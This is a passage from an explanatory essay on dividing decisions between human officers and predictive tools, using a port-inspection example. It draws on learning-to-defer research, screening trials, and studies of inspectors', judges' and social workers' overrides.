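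*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate from past cases where the person does better. For each case they need the features available to the tool, the person's decision and the true answer. Madras and colleagues train the tool and the referral rule to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement:

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\times \text{tool's loss}_i + s_i \times \text{person's loss}_i\big],$$

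where $s_i$ is 1 if the rule refers case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the person's loss is the same in every case, this reduces to the older approach with a fixed cost of referral.

They tested it on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. In one test, they made the decision-maker unreliable for one group, either younger defendants or male patients, by reversing 30% of the decisions about that group. This decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. The learned rule referred more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged well and fewer from the other group.

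A simpler version of the method, with two cut-offs on the tool's score, could not do this because it always puts two cases with the same score in the same band, even if officers are good at one and bad at the other. The port's three bands have the same weakness unless the port also sorts cases by something like cargo type.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "refer" as one more answer that the tool can give. The tool divides a total of 1 between the possible answers and "refer", and then picks the largest share. In training, the penalty for a case with true answer $y$ is

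$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{expert was right}]\,\log q_{\text{refer}},$$

so a larger share for the true answer always lowers the penalty, and a larger share for "refer" lowers it only if the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares end up proportional to the probabilities of the answers and of the expert being right. For machinery, the proportions are 70 to 30 to 90, "refer" has the largest share and the image goes to an officer. For frozen food they are 60 to 40 to 55, and the tool answers.

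Mozannar and Sontag show that the obvious alternative, building the tool first and comparing it with a separate estimate of how often officers are right, can fail if the model is too simple to fit every case. Such a model uses part of its limited capacity on cases that officers would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag's own method can fail too. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that with a restricted family of models, training with such penalties can miss a perfect rule even when the family contains one. They develop penalties that fix this.

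An agency will probably find it harder to get the data than to choose the penalty, because somebody has to record officers' judgements on cases whose true answer is known. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, consult experts only on training cases where the expert's answer would help choose between candidate rules. They matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the usual consultations. But they started with cases whose true answers were known, and a port knows the true answer mainly for containers it has opened.

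### Three bands and 300 openings

The port's tool now scores each consignment, and the port sorts a day's 10,000 into three bands:

| Band | Consignments | Illicit | Share illicit | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,500 | 20 | 0.24% | Release |
| Refer | 1,300 | 80 | 6.2% | An officer reads the file and image |
| Inspect | 200 | 100 | 50% | Open |

This is the same tool that flagged 650 consignments, 160 of them illicit. Those 650 are all the consignments in the inspect band plus the 450 highest-scoring ones in the refer band. Moving the lower cut-off down reduces the number of illicit consignments that nobody considers from the 40 left by the flag to 20.

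Leaving a consignment in the clear band closed costs about 12 on average, well below the 50 for opening it. In the refer band the figure is about 308 and in the inspect band 2,500, so opening all 1,500 consignments in these two bands would pay. The port can open 300. The inspect band takes 200 and yields 100 finds, which leaves 100 openings for the refer band. Suppose the next 100 consignments in order of score contain 20 illicit ones. The port's choices are then:

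| How the port chooses the last 100 | Finds in the refer band | Total finds |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the refer band | 6 | 106 |
| In order of the tool's score | 20 | 120 |
| Officers read all 1,300 files and choose | 40 | 140 |
| Officers who never make a mistake choose | 80 | 180 |

The third row uses the officers described above, who order about 100 openings, covering half the illicit consignments and 5% of the lawful ones. They find 20 more illicit consignments a day than the tool's ranking would. Those extra finds are worth 100,000, and the reading costs 13,000. Officers whose 100 choices contained fewer than 20 illicit consignments would make things worse, however carefully they read. The port can find out whether its officers do better than the tool by comparing their finds with what the tool's next 100 consignments would have yielded.

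Perfect officers would use only 80 of the last 100 openings, and the port would still miss the 20 illicit consignments in the clear band. The port could find those only by opening consignments in that band, and the main reason to open a few there is to check the tool.

Scarcity also changes the cut-offs. Suppose the port opens strictly by score and the 300th consignment has a 15% chance of being illicit. Opening it saves 750 on average. Any other opening has to displace one like it, so the port should count each opening as costing 750, even though it pays only 50. With 750 in place of 50, the average costs become

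- *clear*: $5{,}000p$;
- *open*: $750$;
- *refer*: $10 + p\,(0.5\times 750 + 0.5\times 5{,}000) + (1-p)(0.05\times 750) \approx 47.5 + 2{,}838p$.

Referral is now the cheapest choice when the illicit share is between about 2% and about 25%, compared with 0.5% to 1.5% before. The refer band, at 6.2% illicit, falls inside the new range. If the port could open as much as it liked, it should open everything in that band without asking officers to read the images. Much of the case for having officers read files here therefore depends on the shortage of openings, and it would weaken if the port acquired more inspection bays.

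### When officers' time runs short

Officers' time to read files is also limited. At three minutes each, 1,300 files take 65 hours, or a full working day for about nine officers. If the port has fewer officers, some files in the refer band will go unread.

Economists call the extra charge for using something scarce a *shadow price*. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that it gives the best division of work when each person or model can take only a fixed share of the cases. The rule assigns case $x$ to whichever agent $a$ has the highest value of

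$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a,$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the agent's chance of being right and $\lambda_a$ is the shadow price of its time. With one tool and one group of officers, this means giving officers the cases where their advantage is largest until their time runs out.

In the cargo example, subtracting 10 points for officers' time leaves them with 80 on machinery, against the tool's 70, and 70 on textiles, against the tool's 75. Officers therefore take the machinery and the tool keeps the textiles. A port that ranked cases by the tool's uncertainty would have sent officers the frozen food first. The rule holds even if officers are better at everything, since their time still adds the most where the gap between them and the tool is widest.

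Wu and colleagues estimate each agent's skills during the work. In tests with human annotators, classifiers and language models, their method did better than random assignment with the same workloads. But Wu and colleagues assume the right answer arrives soon after each decision, and when a port releases a container, its officers usually never learn what was in it.

Fixed shares also ignore the clock. Forty containers may arrive in one hour and five in the next, and a referred container has to wait behind the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the queue into the rule. Their system refers a case if the tool's chance of being right is below

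$$1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M(b)$ is the cost of adding one more case to a queue of length $b$. This is Chow's rule with a referral cost that changes with the backlog. If a wrong answer costs 100 and joining an empty queue costs 5, the system refers everything below 95% confidence. If joining a long queue costs 40, it refers only cases below 60%, and when the queue is full it refers none.

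Total waiting time rises quickly with the length of the queue because every case holds up the ones behind it. If officers finish one case per period, the cases in a queue of 10 wait a combined 55 periods to be finished, and those in a queue of 20 wait 210.

Saketos and colleagues tested their rule with language models answering mathematical and medical questions. It helped when questions arrived faster than the experts could answer them, and made no difference when no queue formed. They assumed the experts are always right, so their cut-off accounts for congestion but not for skill. A version that works for frontline officers would need to account for both.

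A cut-off that moves with the queue has drawbacks that don't arise with exam questions. Smugglers who noticed that the port refers fewer cases to officers at busy times could send their goods then. In a visa office, two applicants with identical files could get different treatment because one applied in a busier week. The agency can keep the cut-off fixed and let the queue grow, but then it needs a rule for cases that officers don't reach in time.

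### A test of the whole arrangement

Few studies have worked out the best division of cases between people and a tool and then tested it on new people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did so with online fact-checking. Members of the public, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up. The tool was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without internet access.

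The method depends on one curve. $V(x)$ is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they know that the tool puts the chance of "true" at $x$. The tool's probabilities were calibrated, so simply following them would be right in a share $\max\{x, 1-x\}$ of cases. The tool should settle a case when

$$\max\{x,\,1-x\} > V(x),$$

and a person should decide it otherwise. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the tool's probability alone, so there would be no reason to automate anything. Real people can do worse, by trusting their own impressions too much or by making less effort.

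In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and always saw the tool's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the tool. They did better than the tool when its probability was 50%, getting 62% of those cases right, but worse when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the tool should settle those confident cases and people should decide the ones in between.

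They used the curve to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five on new participants, who judged eight statements under each:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool settles confident cases, people the rest | The tool's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Tool settles confident cases, people the rest | No probability for the individual case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
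| People decide everything | The tool's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | No probability for the individual case | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When the tool settled the high-confidence cases, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than when people saw the probability and made every decision themselves. The average human time per statement also fell from about 45 seconds to 20. The best arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation, so people still contributed something.

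Showing people the probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It added 3.5 points when people had to decide every case. The gain was small for the remaining cases because the curve is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so people did about as well whether the tool leaned slightly towards "true" or slightly towards "false". A port that divides its cases this way might lose little by hiding the scores in its refer band, as Canada's immigration department does with its triage analysis.

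The three signals did as well as exact probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues call this arrangement "Stoplight" because an agency could present it as red, yellow and green, but participants saw one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for its band) rather than a colour. The result supports grouping scores into three well-chosen bands, but it doesn't show that officers would read a red light as 81% or react to it as calmly as to the number.

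The predictions came within 1.6 points for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people working without the tool, who did better than the curve implied. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that statements on which the tool is confident are also easier for people. If the same is true of customs images, officers who receive only the refer band will face the cases that people also find hard, and their success rate on ordinary work will overstate how well they do on those cases.

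An agency has good reasons not to use the cut-offs of 33% and 69% at a port. The participants were laypeople, and an experienced officer may know things about a trader or a route that would raise the curve in the middle. About 65% of the statements were true, whereas 2% of the port's consignments are illicit. The study counted both kinds of mistake equally, nobody was trying to deceive the tool, and there was no queue. The tool was a 2024 model, and the best division shifts with a stronger one. An agency can still borrow the method by plotting its own officers' results against the score they saw, deciding how heavily to weight each kind of mistake, and looking for the range in which officers improve the results.

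### Breast screening as a randomised test

The best evidence on routing real cases by risk comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which a tool first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The tool also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

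The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the tool and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the new system was not more than 20% worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the tool and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

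*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the system also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading. So the programme moved radiologists' attention from low-scoring cases to high-scoring ones and did at least as well as double reading on every main measure.

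At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports giving low-risk cases less human attention but did not test giving them none, as happens in the port's clear band. It also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images, because the radiologists had both. Hospitals find out about many missed cancers within two years, when women fall ill, but most missed contraband is never discovered, so a port that copied the design could not measure the trial's main outcome.

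A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, more closely matches the port's problem of 300 openings. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds cancers that mammograms miss, but there are too few machines and staff to offer it to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the researchers scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared and invited the women in the top 6.9%. They then randomly chose which of the women who agreed would get an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had the scan.

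That is a large benefit from giving a scarce examination to the highest-scoring cases among those a person had passed. But both groups had high scores, so the comparison shows that scanning these women helps, but not that the tool picks them better than another method would. A larger trial of AI in screening in England is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

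### Confident errors and poor calibration

Referral catches the tool's mistakes in cases where its confidence is low. When the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the case goes into the clear band and no officer sees it.

Breast screening shows how common this can be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined Norwegian records with two versions of a scoring tool, including the one MASAI used. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. More than half of these were therefore in the lower scores, where MASAI's system assigns a single reader, though some may not have been visible at screening. A port that tests a new version only on past seizures could likewise mistake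 better scores on known cases for progress on the ones it misses.

Doku (2026) states in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising a confidence cut-off always maintains or improves accuracy on the remaining cases only if there is no *inversion zone*, a range of confidence in which the tool is right more often than it is above that range. Suppose a tool judges 99.9% of consignments correctly when its confidence is between 99% and 99.5%, but only 99.7% when its confidence is higher. A port that narrowed its clear band to confidence above 99.5% would then keep the cases in which the tool is wrong more often.

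Inversion is more likely with some kinds of uncertainty than others. Doku tested cut-offs on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. They worked well when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, as with a new user, but badly when the world had changed. On film ratings split by date, confidence based on the number of past observations did no better than abstaining at random. Measures that accounted for recency, or for disagreement between several models, helped but did not fully solve the problem.

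The equivalent in customs is a firm with thousands of clean declarations, which gets a confident low score and still gets one the week after smugglers buy it. Before introducing a cut-off, Doku advises checking for inversion on data not used to train the tool. At a port, those data should come from a later period than the training data, since a random sample from the same months would not reveal this kind of failure.

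Even a tool that ranks cases in the right order can put them in the wrong bands. The 1% cut-off treats the score as a probability. If the tool's scores are half the true rates, a consignment scored 0.8% has a 1.6% chance of being illicit. The port clears it at an average cost of 80, when opening it would cost 50. Opening the top 300 by score avoids this error because it uses only the order of the scores, but the port still doesn't know which consignments are safe to release without inspection.

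The usual way to correct miscalibrated scores is to group past cases by raw score and replace each score with the share of violations in its group. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 200 groups of statements. The corrected scores can still contain errors that cancel out. If half the consignments scored 1% come by a route where the true rate is 0.2% and half by one where it is 1.8%, the score is right on average but too high for the first route and too low for the second. A port should therefore check calibration separately for routes, cargo types and traders where it has enough cases to do so.

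### Officers' habits and biases

Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that officers are equally accurate whatever cases the referral rule sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It first shows that common referral rules pass on rare kinds of case far more often than others. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, rules that referred roughly a tenth of all images passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. This is partly welcome for a port, which wants officers to see the illicit consignments.

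The researchers then asked 226 laypeople to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without giving them feedback. When half the images were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, that fell to 62%. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that after a long run of identical answers, participants doubted that so many in a row could be the same and switched to the wrong answer. Earlier research on visual search, including simulations with trained airport screeners, found a different error, in which people overlook rare targets.

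The two findings suggest different mistakes at the port, where 94% of the refer band is lawful. Officers might open too many lawful consignments or miss too many illicit ones. Either way, the port should measure their accuracy on the referred cases themselves, in the mix in which they arrive and with the same information on the screen that officers will see in practice. In the fact-checking experiment, people's results without the tool's probability were a poor guide to how well they would do with it.

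A referral rule can also pass on officers' prejudices. Suppose a visa tool is equally unsure about applicants from two countries, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of genuine applicants from one and 15% from the other. Even if the tool refers both groups at the same rate, genuine applicants from the second country face three times the risk of being wrongly refused by an officer. Madras and colleagues simulated a strongly biased decision-maker and trained the referral rule to keep error rates similar between groups. The trained rule referred the two groups at different rates, which partly offset the bias. An agency that did this by nationality would need a legal basis, and correcting the officers' decisions would be a more direct remedy.

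The method also needs a true answer that didn't come from the officers, such as the contents of an opened container. Visa records mostly contain past decisions, and if the agency uses those as the truth, every officer is right by definition. The training data then show no bias, and the rule has no basis for keeping any case away from the officers who are worst at it. To find the 5% and the 15%, the agency would need other evidence, such as second decisions on a sample of files by officers who don't know the first.

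## Whether officers' overrides improve decisions

An *override* is an officer's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Agencies usually defend giving officers the last word with an argument that has three premises:

1. Officers know things about a case that the tool does not.
2. They use that knowledge to correct the tool's errors.
3. Their corrections outweigh the cases in which they overrule a tool that was right.

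The port example assumed all three. Its officers found twice as many illicit consignments in the last 100 openings as the tool's ranking would have, but real officers may not do as well.

The port can open only a limited number of consignments, so an officer who overrides the tool is usually swapping one consignment for another. The swap helps if the added consignment is more likely to be illicit than the one it replaces. Suppose officers drop 30 of the tool's last 100 picks, of which 20% are illicit, and open 30 others from the refer band. They need more than six finds to do better than the tool. If they choose at random from the rest of the band, where 5% are illicit, they can expect to find one or two. Officers who override a decent tool without useful information will therefore find fewer illicit consignments, even if they have no bias.

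### What officers know

In nearly every setting researchers have studied, officers have information that their tools lack. Child-welfare workers hear what a caller says about a family, while their tool uses only past records. Bail judges can read that a defendant is homeless or shows signs of mental illness, which the risk score leaves out. A manager in one city's inspection department told researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more visits as the season approaches, because they get busy and fall behind on hygiene.

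Some tools also miss problems that an inspector would see on a visit. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) describes research on New York restaurants in which Yelp reviews revealed problems that customers notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but gave little information about many that are less visible to customers.

A restaurant inspector choosing where to go next hasn't seen the kitchen yet, so an inspector who overrides the tool has just memory and rules of thumb to go on. Extra information also improves decisions only if it helps predict the outcome. A judge can see a defendant's race, which the risk score doesn't include, but may make worse decisions because of it.

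### A broken score at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally tested the second premise. Workers at its hotline decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop a case if the tool scores the risk of the child being placed outside the home at 18 or more. The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so workers had seen wrong scores.

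*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores a tool showed workers with the scores it should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The longer version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova under the same title, adds that decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so workers weren't simply ignoring it. They appropriately overrode the tool in most cases with wrong scores and avoided missing children whose risk it had underestimated, though they deferred slightly too much when dropping a case required approval. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also substantially smaller than the tool alone would have produced.

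This is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction. The workers could look up the same records as the tool, so some may have noticed that a family's long history had not affected its score. But the benchmark for their decisions was the tool's own corrected score. A worker who resists a miscalculated 6 because the family obviously belongs at 15 has not shown that they can improve on a correctly calculated 15, and most overrides are attempts to improve on a correctly calculated score.

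### The restaurant pilot

In early 2016, a large American city ran a pilot that tested its health inspectors against working algorithmic tools. The inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only about 40% of them, so the order of visits mattered. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the pilot. The detailed figures here come from the team's earlier draft of the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues).

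The city ranked restaurants in three ways:

- Inspectors listed restaurants in the order in which they intended to visit them.
- A simple algorithm used each restaurant's average number of past violations.
- A more sophisticated one, a winner of an open contest, combined past inspections with Yelp data.

It then mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list for each inspector and asked inspectors to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants, but the city did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen those restaurants. Over four periods of about two weeks, the lists contained 1,042 restaurants, and the inspectors got to 361.

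The main analysis covers restaurants in the top 20 of at least one ranking. Violations count for 1, 2 or 5 points depending on how serious they are:

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share visited | Weighted violations per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Sophisticated algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The algorithms' picks had about five more points each than the inspectors' picks, or one extra violation of the most serious kind. The algorithm with Yelp data and a better model did almost no better than the simple average, although the sample was too small to rule out a real difference between the two. Because the list was in random order, inspectors who worked down it would have visited equal shares of all three groups, but they visited their own picks twice as often.

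Inspectors might have had good reasons for overriding the algorithms. The head inspector wanted them to find the riskiest restaurants first, but also to avoid long drives. In the draft, Glaeser and colleagues checked travel distance, overdue inspections, serious violations and restaurants' popularity, and found little sign that the overrides had helped with any of these. Inspectors often drove past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. In the published paper, Kim and colleagues are somewhat more favorable to the inspectors, concluding that they overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other goals, but without improving outcomes overall.

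The inspectors seem to have followed rules of thumb. For example, they considered older restaurants, chains and seafood places risky. The restaurants that only they ranked highly had been open for seven years on average, compared with two or three for the algorithms' picks.

The inspectors' overrides are hard to judge because nobody knows how dirty the unvisited restaurants were. Of the restaurants that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly, inspectors visited 57 and skipped 148. If they could tell which were filthy and visited only those, the 57 would be much dirtier than the 148, and the algorithms would get credit for the inspectors' judgement. By the port's swap test, inspectors were right to skip the 148 if those restaurants averaged fewer than 6.8 points, the average at the places they visited instead.

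Glaeser and colleagues looked for this kind of selection by checking whether inspectors had picked from the top of the algorithms' rankings, and found that they hadn't. But the rankings reflect only the data the algorithms used, so the check can't detect inspectors who chose well using their own knowledge, as the case for overrides assumes. Even so, for the overrides to have improved decisions, inspectors would have needed to separate restaurants averaging almost 12 points from others averaging under 7, while choosing restaurants averaging 6.8 from their own lists, which is possible but rather unlikely. A city could have tested this by sending inspectors to a random sample of the restaurants they skipped.

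The findings also call for caution because a restaurant's past violations may partly reflect a strict inspector, and because the city asked inspectors where they intended to go rather than where they expected to find violations. The city dropped data-based targeting after a few years. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to set priorities.

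### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Research on bail decisions deals better with the selection problem. Judges, though not frontline officers, face a similar choice under time pressure, with a score and a recommendation in front of them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law required the judges to release most defendants while minimising *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

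A lenient judge and a strict judge can't be compared on misconduct alone, since someone who releases more people takes more risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

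The second term is the hard one, because the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. Nobody can observe what they would have done. This is the problem of *selective labels*: the truth becomes known only for some cases, and somebody's decision determines which. Angelova and colleagues got round it in three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants.
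2. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released.
3. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate for everyone below that score, including those whom some judges would have jailed.

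The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate among them is 13.8%. A judge who released the same share of defendants and had a 16% misconduct rate would therefore do 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

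These results depend on extending the line correctly and on the judges having no other legitimate goal. The first assumption looks safe enough, since a more cautious method still put at least 87% of judges below the algorithm. The researchers also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. Many officers have less clearly defined goals, so an agency that copied the method would first have to decide what its officers are trying to achieve.

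The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rates fell after they heard a case about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious felony while on pretrial release, but the better judges' rates did not. The better judges did not override the score less often and had no more experience, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

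So all the judges satisfied the first premise, but for most of them the third was false.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Judges who saw it agreed with its recommendation slightly more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. Following the recommendations alone tended to produce worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people who would have caused no trouble would have been given cash bail.

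The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in over a third of cases and the judge imposed it in about a quarter, so part of the tool's poor result may come from a cut-off that was too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. Overrides can correct a badly chosen cut-off even if the officer ranks cases no better than the tool, but moving the cut-off would take less effort. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the Wisconsin experiment also involved only one judge.

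### A trial in which discretion helped

The strongest evidence for the whole argument comes from Grimon and Mills, who ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American county's child-protection service. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

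Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Hospital records are a strong measure because they don't depend on what the service decided to investigate. The teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, and they did not simply choose the cases with the highest scores.

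Notes from the meetings suggest why. With the family's history already summarized in a score, the teams talked more about what had changed since, such as who now lived in the home. A foster-care score measures how high a child's risk is, but the teams may also have considered how much an investigation would reduce that risk, which is what an agency wants to know. A family that three agencies already visit could have a high score but gain little from visits by a fourth.

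The trial compared teams with the tool to teams without it. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams would have done better than the tool alone, but this estimate is less certain than the 21% figure. The trial therefore shows that a tool can help people who make the final decision, and makes it likely, though not certain, that their overrides improved decisions.

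Several things could explain why these workers succeeded where most of the bail judges failed. They decided in groups, heard fresh information about each case and had a clear idea of what went into the score. The bail judges usually made up their minds alone, from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so an agency can't tell which matters most. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on courts and find that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

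### What the experiments add up to

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks these results down by which was better alone. Combining the two improved performance by 0.46 when people were better and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was.

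People who make better decisions than a tool overall seem to know fairly well when to overrule it, while people who make worse decisions overrule it in the wrong cases or use it too little.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 newer results on generative systems from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison. The combination did better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

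The update shows that the pattern still holds with much stronger AI. It provides less evidence about risk scores, because it excluded simple predictive models and its experiments range from writing to medicine. For a port, the finding about divided work is probably the most useful. It supports letting officers decide whole bands of cases rather than having them second-guess the tool on every case.

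### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of government technology, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that evidence of this kind undermines the usual policy of human oversight altogether. Such policies assume that people can reliably tell a tool's good advice from its bad advice, which Green argues they mostly cannot. He considers the policies harmful because they make flawed tools look acceptable, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and because they direct blame at that person instead of at the vendor and the agency's leaders.

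Green would move oversight from individual officers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that its officers can carry out the checks it plans to assign them. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

The two child-protection studies partly answer Green's doubts, because they show that the abilities he questions exist in some places. Workers in Allegheny County noticed bad scores, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used a tool well without simply following it. Institutional review before adoption couldn't have caught the Allegheny glitch, which arose in live use, because such a review covers the tool in general and not the score on a particular family's file. Automatic checks on the tool's inputs might have caught the zeros sooner, but somebody has to think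 of each check in advance.

Green's central demand still stands. Oversight laws typically require that a person be able to override a tool, whereas Green wants evidence that the person's overrides help. A service with results like Grimon and Mills's could meet that standard. The restaurant department could not have, and in the bail court only about a tenth of the judges could have. The proposal's weakness is that a small health department can't run a trial with thousands of cases before it buys a ranking tool. If such a trial is required, the department may keep a worse method that it never had to justify.

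### Designing the right to override

One option between full discretion and none is to let officers overrule the tool only for a stated reason that it could not have taken into account, such as a tip from an informant, a forged document or an obvious error in the data. This would allow what the Allegheny workers did and exclude "seafood places are usually dirty", which past inspection data can test better than an inspector can. Recording the reasons would also let the agency find out which ones work. If the port's officers find contraband in 30% of the consignments they open on a tip and 4% of those they open because a driver seemed nervous, the agency should keep accepting tips as a reason and stop accepting nervousness.

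A closed list of override reasons will eventually exclude something important that nobody foresaw, so it needs an "other" category with a written explanation. The paperwork should be short. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%, apparently because it changed what judges risked with each decision. If a recommendation alone has that much influence, adding a long form could discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

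The second option is to give officers feedback on their overrides. At the port, an officer who adds a consignment to the day's openings learns the result within hours, but never learns what was in the one it displaced. The port can't assume that 20% of the displaced consignments were illicit, because the officer may be good at choosing which ones to drop. It would have to open a random sample of them, which is the check the restaurant pilot lacked. Officers should see the tool's mistakes alongside their own. Glaeser and colleagues note earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm err stopped following it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

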